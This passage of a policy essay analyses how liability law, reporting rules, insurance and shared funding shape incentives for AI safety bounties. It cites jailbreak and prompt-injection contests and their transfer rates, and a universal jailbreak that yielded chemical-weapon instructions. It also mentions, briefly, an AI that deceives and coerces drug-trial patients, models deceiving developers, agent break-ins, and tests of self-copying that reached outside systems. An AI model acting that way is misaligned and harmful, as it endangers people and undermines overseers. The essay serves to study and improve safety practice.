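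Contracts can reduce what customers recover. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use capped its liability to a user at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. If a court enforced the cap, someone on a $20-a-month plan who lost $50,000 because her assistant leaked a document could recover at most $240. The terms shouldn't limit claims by people who never agreed to them. But negligence law mainly protects against physical injury and property damage, so a third party who loses only money may have no claim at all. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow such claims when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

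The European Union is moving to strict liability for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) confirms that software includes cloud services and AI systems. Each member state must pass its own law to apply the directive, and some are late. Only Hungary had done so by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline.

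Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table shows how these rules apply to harms like those discussed earlier.

| Harm | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Injury or death from a biological weapon made with a chatbot's help | Possibly, if a court found the safeguards defective |
| Medically recognised psychological harm to a user | Yes, if a defect caused it |
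| Loss of private files that an agent deleted | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Leak of saved conversations | Not for the leak alone |
| Money sent to a fraudster | Not for the financial loss alone |
| Break-in at another company | No |

A victim who falls outside the directive may still have a claim under other laws, such as privacy laws. But the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

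Where the directive applies, it gives developers several reasons to want reports. A developer that still controls its product can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. It owes no less if a criminal also helped cause the harm, and it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

Ignorance of a defect also does little to protect a developer under the directive. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this defence depends on what experts could have found, whether or not the company looked. If the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company can prove otherwise. For the harms it covers, the directive therefore seems to give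 developers more reason to search for defects than American negligence law does.

### A firm cannot pay more than it owns

Even under strict liability, a developer has no financial reason to care about damage beyond what would bankrupt it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats $100,000 of damage as though it would cost him $30,000.

Shavell showed that negligence can do better than strict liability when a firm's assets are worth less than the harm it could cause. A careful firm pays nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely to have to pay. Such a firm may therefore take full care under negligence, but if its assets are small enough, it will be careless under either rule.

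Ramakrishnan applies this to an AI developer that is worth $5 billion, might cause a $200 billion disaster, and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures, using $5 billion as the developer's loss in a disaster.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
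|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic measures, though society would be much better off with the comprehensive ones. If courts treated the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on them and owe nothing. But if courts required the comprehensive measures, the developer would do better to stick with the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive measures. By his numbers, that incentive would be enough only if the developer were worth more than about $30 billion. The leading AI developers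 are worth much more than that, but a disaster could also cost far more than $200 billion.

Suppose the developer has the basic measures in place and a bounty would lower the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9%. Under strict liability, that reduction is worth $5 million to the developer, compared with $200 million to society.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a disaster in advance, because afterward there may be no company left to pay or nobody left to sue it. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases they can handle when the harm shares causes with a possible catastrophe.

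In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), the example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them instead, and some become ill and sue. If training and releasing the system also created a one in a million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe one millionth of the value of human extinction, spread across all such cases. Each victim would receive

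S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from disasters that the developer could never pay for. C<sub>P</sub> is the victim's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. E<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the victim's expected harm would also halve that risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all harms that courts can compensate.

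Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, so N is $1 billion. If the model's smaller harms total $50 million and one patient lost $500,000, her share is 1%. She would receive $10 million in punitive damages if precautions against her injury were of average value in preventing a disaster, and $5 million if they were half as valuable.

A developer that expected to pay these sums would bear nearly all the harm from a dangerous jailbreak, even if no victim of the disaster could sue. In the simple model, it would offer the full $200,000. It would also care about which reports it bought, because preventing small accidents would not reduce its punitive damages unless this also made disasters less likely or eliminated small accidents entirely.

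That exception is a weakness. A reader of Weil's summary worried that the proposal would discourage only small incidents, and Weil agreed that companies might eliminate these warnings without doing much about catastrophic risk. A developer could do this with a bounty that pays generously for flaws likely to lead to lawsuits and nothing for rarer, more dangerous ones. To counter this, Weil would give E<sub>P</sub> a lot of weight in the formula. He concedes that his approach would work badly if the worst disasters come without smaller accidents first.

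In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil suggests that testers estimate the chance that a model could cause each kind of disaster, and the chance that it would do so if it could. He accepts that estimating risks that never came about is a formidable challenge. Two experts might reasonably differ by a factor of ten, so an injured patient could be awarded either $10 million or $1 million, depending on whose estimate was used.

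American courts would also have to change their rules on punitive damages substantially. They award these damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

Weil's proposal would still leave out some of the benefits of a bounty. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) notes that liability alone does not effectively solve public good problems, so it would not reward a developer for protecting its competitors' users.

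### Reporting and audit laws

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Few bounty reports would trigger this duty. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A new jailbreak is not an incident in itself. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 caused no known injuries, so they probably don't qualify either, unless a model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe much more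 likely.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for the public to contact them, but they don't have to reply to reports, fix the problems or pay the people who report them. The law requires much more for employees who assess catastrophic risks. Large developers must let them report anonymously and give them monthly updates on the investigation. The public can also report incidents to the state, which must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

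The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.1% of the law's $1 billion damage threshold, which is too small to add much to the share of harm that a developer pays for. The law may still affect bounties, because large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined for not following it. A developer that promised a bounty in its framework would have to keep running it or publish the change and the reasons for it. It could avoid this obligation by leaving the bounty out of the framework.

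New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might ask how a developer handles outside reports, which would make it harder for the developer to ignore them.

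The EU AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, hundreds of times California's limit. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives them between two and 15 days to make a first report of an incident, depending on the harm. The code lists bug bounties among the methods developers can use, but the Act doesn't require them.

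The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) comes closest to requiring an external reporting programme. It covers software and devices sold in the EU, including remote processing they depend on. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also have a vulnerability disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. The Act's preamble says manufacturers should be able to pay researchers through bounties, but bounties are optional. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. These duties concern cybersecurity, so they would apply to a leak of saved conversations but probably not to a jailbreak that only produces dangerous advice.

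Neither SB 53 nor any of these European laws requires developers to run a bounty that pays outsiders to find flaws before they cause harm. Legislators have mostly required developers to tell officials about harm that has already happened.

### How insurance could reward a bounty

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for an accident that would cost $100 million, and puts the chance at 1% a year. It would have to charge at least $1 million a year to cover the expected claims. If it believed a bug bounty programme would lower the chance to 0.8%, it could cut the annual premium by $200,000, and the developer would save money if the programme cost less than that each year.

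An insurance discount for running a bug bounty encourages care only if the insurer can tell whether the programme works. Shavell found that insurance leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, but can make them careless if insurers cannot. An insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has a particular safety device, but not how well the plant trains its staff. Similarly, it can easily check that an AI developer has a bounty, but not whether the developer's engineers take the reports seriously, so a developer might run a token programme to get the discount. To help judge the programme, an insurer could ask for repair times and a sample of rejected reports.

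A developer that might be unable to pay for a disaster also has less reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven tenths of his premium would pay for damage that he would otherwise leave to the victims. Governments could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this also tends to reduce care if insurers cannot observe how much care is taken. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous models, so a developer could release a model only after persuading an insurer to cover it at a price the developer could afford.

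Insurance also depends on liability. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out that a company has nothing to insure if it doesn't have to compensate victims.

In 2026, many insurers were trying to avoid AI risks altogether. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Some start-ups, however, are competing to help price AI risks and provide cover. They include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, according to an article from the Institute for Law & AI whose author works for AIUC.

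The exclusions could indirectly encourage developers to fund bounties. A travel agency whose policy excludes its chatbot's mistakes has to cover their cost itself, so it should be willing to pay more for a safer model, as in Tsoy's analysis. It might also stop using the chatbot. The exclusions don't help strangers who have no claim against the agency.

### When it costs more to know

Like Wagner, Ramakrishnan worries that testing can give victims evidence, and adds that proof of what the developer knew can lead to punitive damages. In the simple model, this risk can easily remove the reason for a bounty.

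Suppose a flaw would do $1,000,000 of harm. A developer that doesn't know about the flaw expects to pay 3% of the harm, or $30,000. If it has received a report and fails to fix the flaw, it expects to pay 30%, or $300,000. With a 90% chance of a successful repair, its expected payment after a report is still $30,000, but handling the report costs another $10,000. The developer is therefore $10,000 worse off before it pays the researcher anything. For a jailbreak with only a 50% chance of repair, it would be $130,000 worse off.

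If a developer had to pay 30% of the harm whether or not it knew about the flaw, a report with a 90% chance of leading to a repair would save it $260,000, and it would offer a bounty of $130,000. Higher damages can therefore lead a developer to offer a bounty or to withdraw one, depending on whether they also apply to developers that didn't look for flaws.

Strict liability narrows the gap because victims no longer have to show that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan doubts that it would solve the problem, because victims still have to prove what caused their harm, and that evidence would cost the developer more under strict liability. The developer might therefore try to avoid having it. For example, it might release a model for anyone to download, so that it has no records connecting the model to a crime. Under negligence, a jury could hold that decision against the developer.

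To give developers a reason to look for problems, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that harms someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Legislatures could also penalize developers that fail to employ independent investigators, and make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that these changes would be enough, and argues that regulators or independent experts must be able to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

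A law could also reduce the legal risk developers take on when they learn of a flaw. For example, it could stop victims from using a bounty report as proof of recklessness for 90 days while the developer tries to repair the flaw. This would encourage reports, but anyone harmed during those 90 days might recover less. Limiting the protection to punitive damages would reduce this problem, because victims could still claim compensation for their losses.

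Courts could also count a good programme as evidence of reasonable care. They would need to check how quickly the developer answered reports and how many it acted on, because otherwise a developer that collected reports without reading them would get the same credit.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they choose to meet standards set by private bodies under government supervision. A certified developer would face less legal risk from a report about a jailbreak, but it would also save less in legal costs by fixing the jailbreak. Whether it paid for such reports would then depend mostly on whether the private body required it to.

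### Evidence from conventional security

Bounties spread through the software industry without strict liability. Netscape and Google started theirs when American vendors could usually leave customers to bear the cost of security flaws. The CISA order of 2020 required disclosure policies but not bounties, so it provides little evidence on whether legal duties lead to payment.

Insurers have had some success with simpler measures. They were nervous about covering cyberattacks in the 2010s, which helped make multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity at login) standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Insurers can check fairly easily whether a company uses it, but they can check less easily how a company responds to bug reports. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, expect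 insurance to reward safer AI as fire insurance once rewarded safer buildings, but all three have ties to AIUC. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw a more sceptical lesson from cyber insurance.

Lawsuits can also reveal flaws that a company would have kept quiet about. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that lawyers for injured drivers helped bring about car recalls, and several studies in which the threat to a company's reputation deterred it more than damages did. But interviews by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods suggested that fear of lawsuits can discourage written reports.

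The timing of AI bounties doesn't suggest that the new American laws created them. Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks in 2024, well before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI opened its public safety bounty less than three months after that date, but the law didn't require it.

The EU directive should provide a better test because it covers some harms but leaves out others caused by flaws that are about as easy to fix. A developer is exposed to a claim under the directive if its agent deletes a person's private files, but may not be if the agent sends those files to a stranger. If developers begin to pay more for reports of flaws that delete files than for reports of flaws that leak them, the most likely explanation will be that the directive shifted the cost of deletion to developers.

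## Bounties paid for by governments, charities or groups of developers

California's and Europe's reporting laws don't make developers pay outsiders to look for flaws, and a developer that bears little of the harm from a flaw has little reason to pay voluntarily. If a report mainly benefits the public, the money may have to come from somewhere else, such as a group of developers that share the flaw, a charity or the taxpayer.

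### Free-riding among developers

Suppose four developers sell models with the same flaw. A report of the flaw would cost $25,000 and save each developer $10,000. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $15,000, so none would. If the four split the cost, each would pay $6,250 and end up $3,750 better off.

Each developer would do better still as a free rider, benefiting without paying. If one stays out and the other three go ahead, they pay about $8,333 each and still gain a little, while the free rider keeps its full $10,000 benefit. If two stay out, the other two would have to pay $12,500 each, more than the $10,000 benefit, so they would not go ahead. A contract that takes effect only when all four sign would remove the incentive to free-ride, but any one of them could refuse to sign unless it got a discount.

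This problem is probably worst for careful developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer with a well-defended model may therefore help its rivals a lot when it buys a report, and gain little when they buy one.

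The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, draws the same conclusion in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and contestants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which may exaggerate how easily flaws carry over. The contest covered only prompt injection, so the figures may not apply to jailbreaks for biological information.

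Rivals benefit only if they hear about the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say the non-disclosure agreements in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological programmes leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn other affected developers. Secrecy prevents free-riding, but it is wasteful because the $25,000 protects one company's users when it could have protected four companies'. Anthropic's newer channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks lets researchers tell other developers, but it covers one model and pays nothing.

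Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks (*FMF Information Sharing*). The agreement is voluntary, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, and it does not cover sharing the cost of finding vulnerabilities. Sharing makes each report more useful to the group, but it also gives each member a reason to wait for someone else to pay for one.

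Even a perfect agreement among the developers would not account for harm to other people. In the example, the four developers would together pay at most $40,000 for a report, even if the flaw would do others $1,000,000 of harm.

### Levermore's three designs

Levermore thought safety bounties needed charitable or public money because safety is a public good. He proposed three designs in the Rethink Priorities report. The table lists them in his order, which reflects his impression of how much each would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

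| Design | Who runs it | Who can enter | Largest prize | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | An independent organisation or a government | Anyone | $1 million | Up to $500,000 and four months of staff time |
| Contest judged by a panel | The developer | Anyone | $10,000 | $50,000 and about six weeks of staff time |
| Vetted researchers on private systems | The developer, with outside vetting | About 20 people | $100,000 | $260,000 and at least four months of staff time |

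In the first design, an organisation that already audits models publishes a list of things a model should not be able to do, such as copying itself to another computer. The auditor has tried and failed to get existing models to do them. Anyone who gets a model to do one of them wins a prize, with larger prizes for the abilities that are hardest to demonstrate. Levermore did not expect anyone to win the top prize in a trial.

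He preferred this design partly because people outside the companies could organise it without waiting for a developer to act. He had also learned from the organisers of other AI prizes that talented people spend more time when the criteria for winning are precise. A winning entry would also reveal an ability that professional auditors had missed, whereas OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest had mostly produced more examples of known problems.

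The ranking depends heavily on what a bounty is for. Someone who shows that a model can copy itself has not found a mistake that an engineer can patch, so this design is more useful for warning of dangers than for fixing them. It therefore suits a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release better than a developer with a product to fix. The rules are also hard to write, and the company whose model is being tested may see a contest run by an outsider as hostile.

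The second design is cheap and easy for a developer to organise, but the developer also judges the entries. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) discusses such a contest, in which OpenAI offered $500,000 for new flaws in two models. The prize money was ten times the amount in Levermore's estimate. Weedon asks who decides which risks count, and points out that the contest did not emphasise familiar harms such as misinformation or child sexual abuse material. OpenAI had released the models for anyone to download and modify, so it could not repair copies that people already had. That makes $500,000 a lot to pay, though OpenAI could use the results to improve later models.

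Adam Gleave suggested to Levermore a variation on the judged contest that would be less risky for entrants. A researcher would propose a problem she thinks she can demonstrate, and before she starts work, the organiser would tell her what a successful demonstration would earn.

In the third design, researchers spend a week testing an unreleased model. They pass a background check, sign a non-disclosure agreement and may get tools that ordinary users don't have. Levermore thought their findings would be more novel and useful, and that the practice might spread to testing models during training. Only a developer can offer this access, so a charity could help pay for the programme but couldn't run it alone.

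### What public and pooled money has bought

The US Department of Defense ran Hack the Pentagon in April and May 2016. According to a department document, the programme had 1,410 participants and received 1,189 reports, of which 138 (12%) described valid, distinct flaws. The programme cost $150,000, and about half of that went to the researchers. According to USDS's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, the department fixed all 138 flaws, which its earlier tests had missed, and estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit.

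A later week-long contest produced 349 usable reports for $75,000 in bounties, according to The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities*. These are good results for the money, but the Pentagon was paying to protect its own systems. It could give researchers permission to test them, and it had a team ready to fix the flaws they found. A government that paid for reports of flaws in a company's chatbot would have neither advantage.

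The Internet Bug Bounty is a closer precedent, because its funders paid for reports of flaws in software that they used but did not own. Volunteers maintain much of this software and give it away. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* says that leading software companies funded the programme and that it had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012. Sharing the cost made the programme possible, but it awarded an average of only roughly $110,000 a year, about a third of what Google's own open-source bounty paid in 2025.

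Under the Internet Bug Bounty's rules, a researcher had to report a flaw to the software's maintainers first and could claim a reward only after the maintainers had fixed and announced it. The researcher received 80% of the reward and the software project received 20%.

The programme has been paused since March while HackerOne reconsiders how to balance rewards for finding flaws with support for fixing them. Some projects depended heavily on the pool. Node.js, which develops widely used software for running web services, had taken part since 2016 and had to stop paying rewards because it had no budget of its own.

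Governments have also backed contests to break AI models. In August 2023, the White House supported one at the DEF CON conference, where hackers tested models from eight companies. According to Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023), the organisers hosted 2,200 sessions of 50 minutes each and hid the models behind code names. A developer may find it easier to take part when its rivals do too and contestants can't tell whose model has failed.

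The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the main sponsor of a larger contest in March and April 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran the contest, reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which about 62,000 succeeded. The contest awarded $171,800 to 161 people, or less than $3 per success. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe had a prize pool of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successes, or under $5 per success.

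These prices understate the cost of finding each distinct attack, because many successful attacks were near copies of each other. In Dziemian and colleagues' data, 63 successful attacks used almost the same text. The organisers measured how often attacks worked, but not how many flaws the developers later repaired. But unlike any developer's own bounty, the contests got rival developers to help pay for tests of one another's models, with government staff involved in the judging or analysis.

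Most of the public money for testing AI models goes to employees rather than bounty hunters. AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing, and it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, which would pay for 20 trials of Levermore's most expensive design, excluding staff costs. Another British public agency, ARIA, plans an arena where AI agents will run small businesses, with a prize pool of several million pounds. Some teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in the agents.

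Mozilla already runs a permanent bounty program, 0DIN, for flaws in other companies' models. Its October 2026 terms offer between $500 and $15,000 and cover widely used models from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic (0DIN, 2026). A researcher can outline a finding and get an estimate of the reward before revealing the details.

Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, offers more for extracting a model's weights, which hurts the developer, than for jailbreaks, which can hurt other people, even though Mozilla bears none of the developer's losses. Its *Program Scope* lists $15,000 for extracting weights and $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards, although the programme's terms allow up to $5,000 for a serious jailbreak. A way to extract weights is presumably much harder to find, and jailbreaks are common. Since Mozilla ranks these flaws in much the same order as developers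 do, the low value developers put on jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it first appears that they are leaving other people to bear the harm.

### Permission, repairs and dangerous findings

An outside organisation can offer a reward for flaws in a developer's model, but it cannot guarantee that the developer will allow researchers to look for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protection for security research may not apply when a programme excludes jailbreaks. A researcher could therefore earn $1,000 from Mozilla but lose her account with the developer. Levermore advised organisers to seek the developer's consent first, and to go ahead without it only if the refusal was not based on reasonable safety concerns. Models that anyone can download avoid much of this problem, but an outside bounty cannot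 cover a system that the developer uses only internally.

Outside funding also doesn't oblige developers to fix the flaws researchers find. Mozilla tries to contact the affected company, which can choose whether to receive the full report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several leading developers before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these companies still dispute how serious a flaw is and don't guarantee to act on it.

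The value of these bounties depends heavily on how likely the developer is to repair the problems reported. In the simple model, with $1,000,000 of harm and a handling cost of $10,000, a report with a 90% chance of leading to a repair is worth $890,000 to society. If the developer mostly ignores reports from outsiders and the chance is 10%, the same report is worth $90,000.

The Internet Bug Bounty paid only after a repair. Under that rule, an AI researcher would receive nothing if the developer didn't repair the flaw she reported. If half of all valid reports led to a repair, a $50,000 reward would be worth $25,000 to her on average. A fund could instead pay part of the reward when it confirmed the flaw and the rest after the repair.

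A threat to publish can pressure a slow company to fix a flaw. If the flaw is in an application built on a model, the company has up to 120 days to fix it before 0DIN publishes it. If the flaw is in a model itself, 0DIN waits until it judges that the flaw no longer seriously affects mainstream models. Waiting is sensible while a jailbreak would still work, but it means that a developer that does nothing faces no deadline.

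Testing models for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. Levermore worried that someone trying to prove that a model could run a phishing scam might test it on real people, or that a model being tested for the ability to copy itself might succeed on the open internet. Professional auditors try to contain such tests, but in 2026 even OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests reached other organisations' systems. Levermore recommended reviewing the risks every year and stopping the bounties if they became too dangerous.

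An outside organisation would also have to store what it bought, and a collection of working jailbreaks for several companies' models would be worth stealing. Dziemian and colleagues limited this risk by dividing the results of their contest. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on freely downloadable ones, while the British and American government institutes received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks that had failed on all the closed models. A charity could copy this arrangement, though governments are probably better at keeping secrets about biological weapons.

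### Subsidising companies that could afford to pay

A charity's payments for reports may partly replace money the developer would have spent. For example, the developer in the second row of the first table bears 3% of the harm and would offer $8,500 by itself. If a charity added $10,000 to whatever the developer offered, the developer's best response would be to cut its own share to $3,500. The total reward would then be $13,500, only $5,000 more than without the charity, so half of the charity's money would in effect go to the developer. If the charity added $17,000 or more, the developer would contribute nothing.

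A charity that wanted to offer the full $200,000 would therefore have to pay all of it. The developer would gain $17,000 from each report, compared with an expected gain of about $360 when it ran its own bounty. Society would still gain about $790,000, so the subsidy would be unfair but not wasteful. But the charity might do more good by spending the money elsewhere, and a developer that expected charitable money might delay starting its own programme.

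Charities could reduce the subsidy by paying only for reports of flaws that developers openly refuse to pay for. Their money would then replace less of the developers' own spending, but they would buy more reports that nobody had agreed to act on.

### A levy, a pooled fund or a public budget

There are at least three ways to fund a permanent programme, including a compulsory levy on developers and a pooled fund that developers can choose to join.

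| Source of money | Who pays | Who controls the scope | Can a developer avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers that join, perhaps with charities | The members, unless they give up control | Yes, by not joining |
| Levy | Every developer the law covers | Whoever the law names | Only if the law doesn't cover it |
| Public budget | Taxpayers | A government agency | Yes, apart from its ordinary taxes |

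Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would be close to a pooled fund. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them against a common standard and notify all the affected developers at once. After giving developers time to fix the problem, it would let the researcher publish her findings and would pay her a bounty funded by the participating developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks researchers had found in each model and how long the fixes took.

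Their model is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. Part of a similar system already exists for AI. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a reporting system meant to improve coordination when a flaw affects several developers, though developers still decide whether to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say this system can send reports directly into the centre's process.

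A pooled fund suits flaws that hurt its members' customers, such as prompt injection, but is less suited to flaws that hurt other people, because members can leave if the scope becomes expensive or embarrassing. Funders can also gain control of the fund over time. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable donors supported a fund for independent safety research. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first, but when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the developers' own forum took over. The fund gives grants, not bounties, but a bounty fund could also come to be run by the developers who finance it.

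A levy could pay for reports that no voluntary group would buy. To offer a $200,000 bounty, the four developers in the earlier example would have to pay $50,000 each for a report that saves each of them $10,000. They would not agree to this, even though the bounty could be well worth offering if the flaw threatened $1,000,000 of harm. Even a low rate could raise enough money. If the developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.01% would raise $10 million a year. But a levy on revenue would collect almost nothing from a developer that gives its models away, and one country's levy might not reach developers elsewhere.

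Government funding is the quickest option, since AISI and CAISI already test models and help run contests. Taxpayers would be paying to find flaws in products that earn other people money, although those flaws could hurt taxpayers too. The scope would depend on politics. For example, one government might pay for reports of discrimination by chatbots, and the next might stop.

A levy on developers, with an independent body deciding which flaws the bounties cover, seems the best way to address harm to third parties, because developers would pay without choosing which flaws to ignore. The scheme would also need a legal duty on developers to answer the reports it paid for, which only a government can impose.
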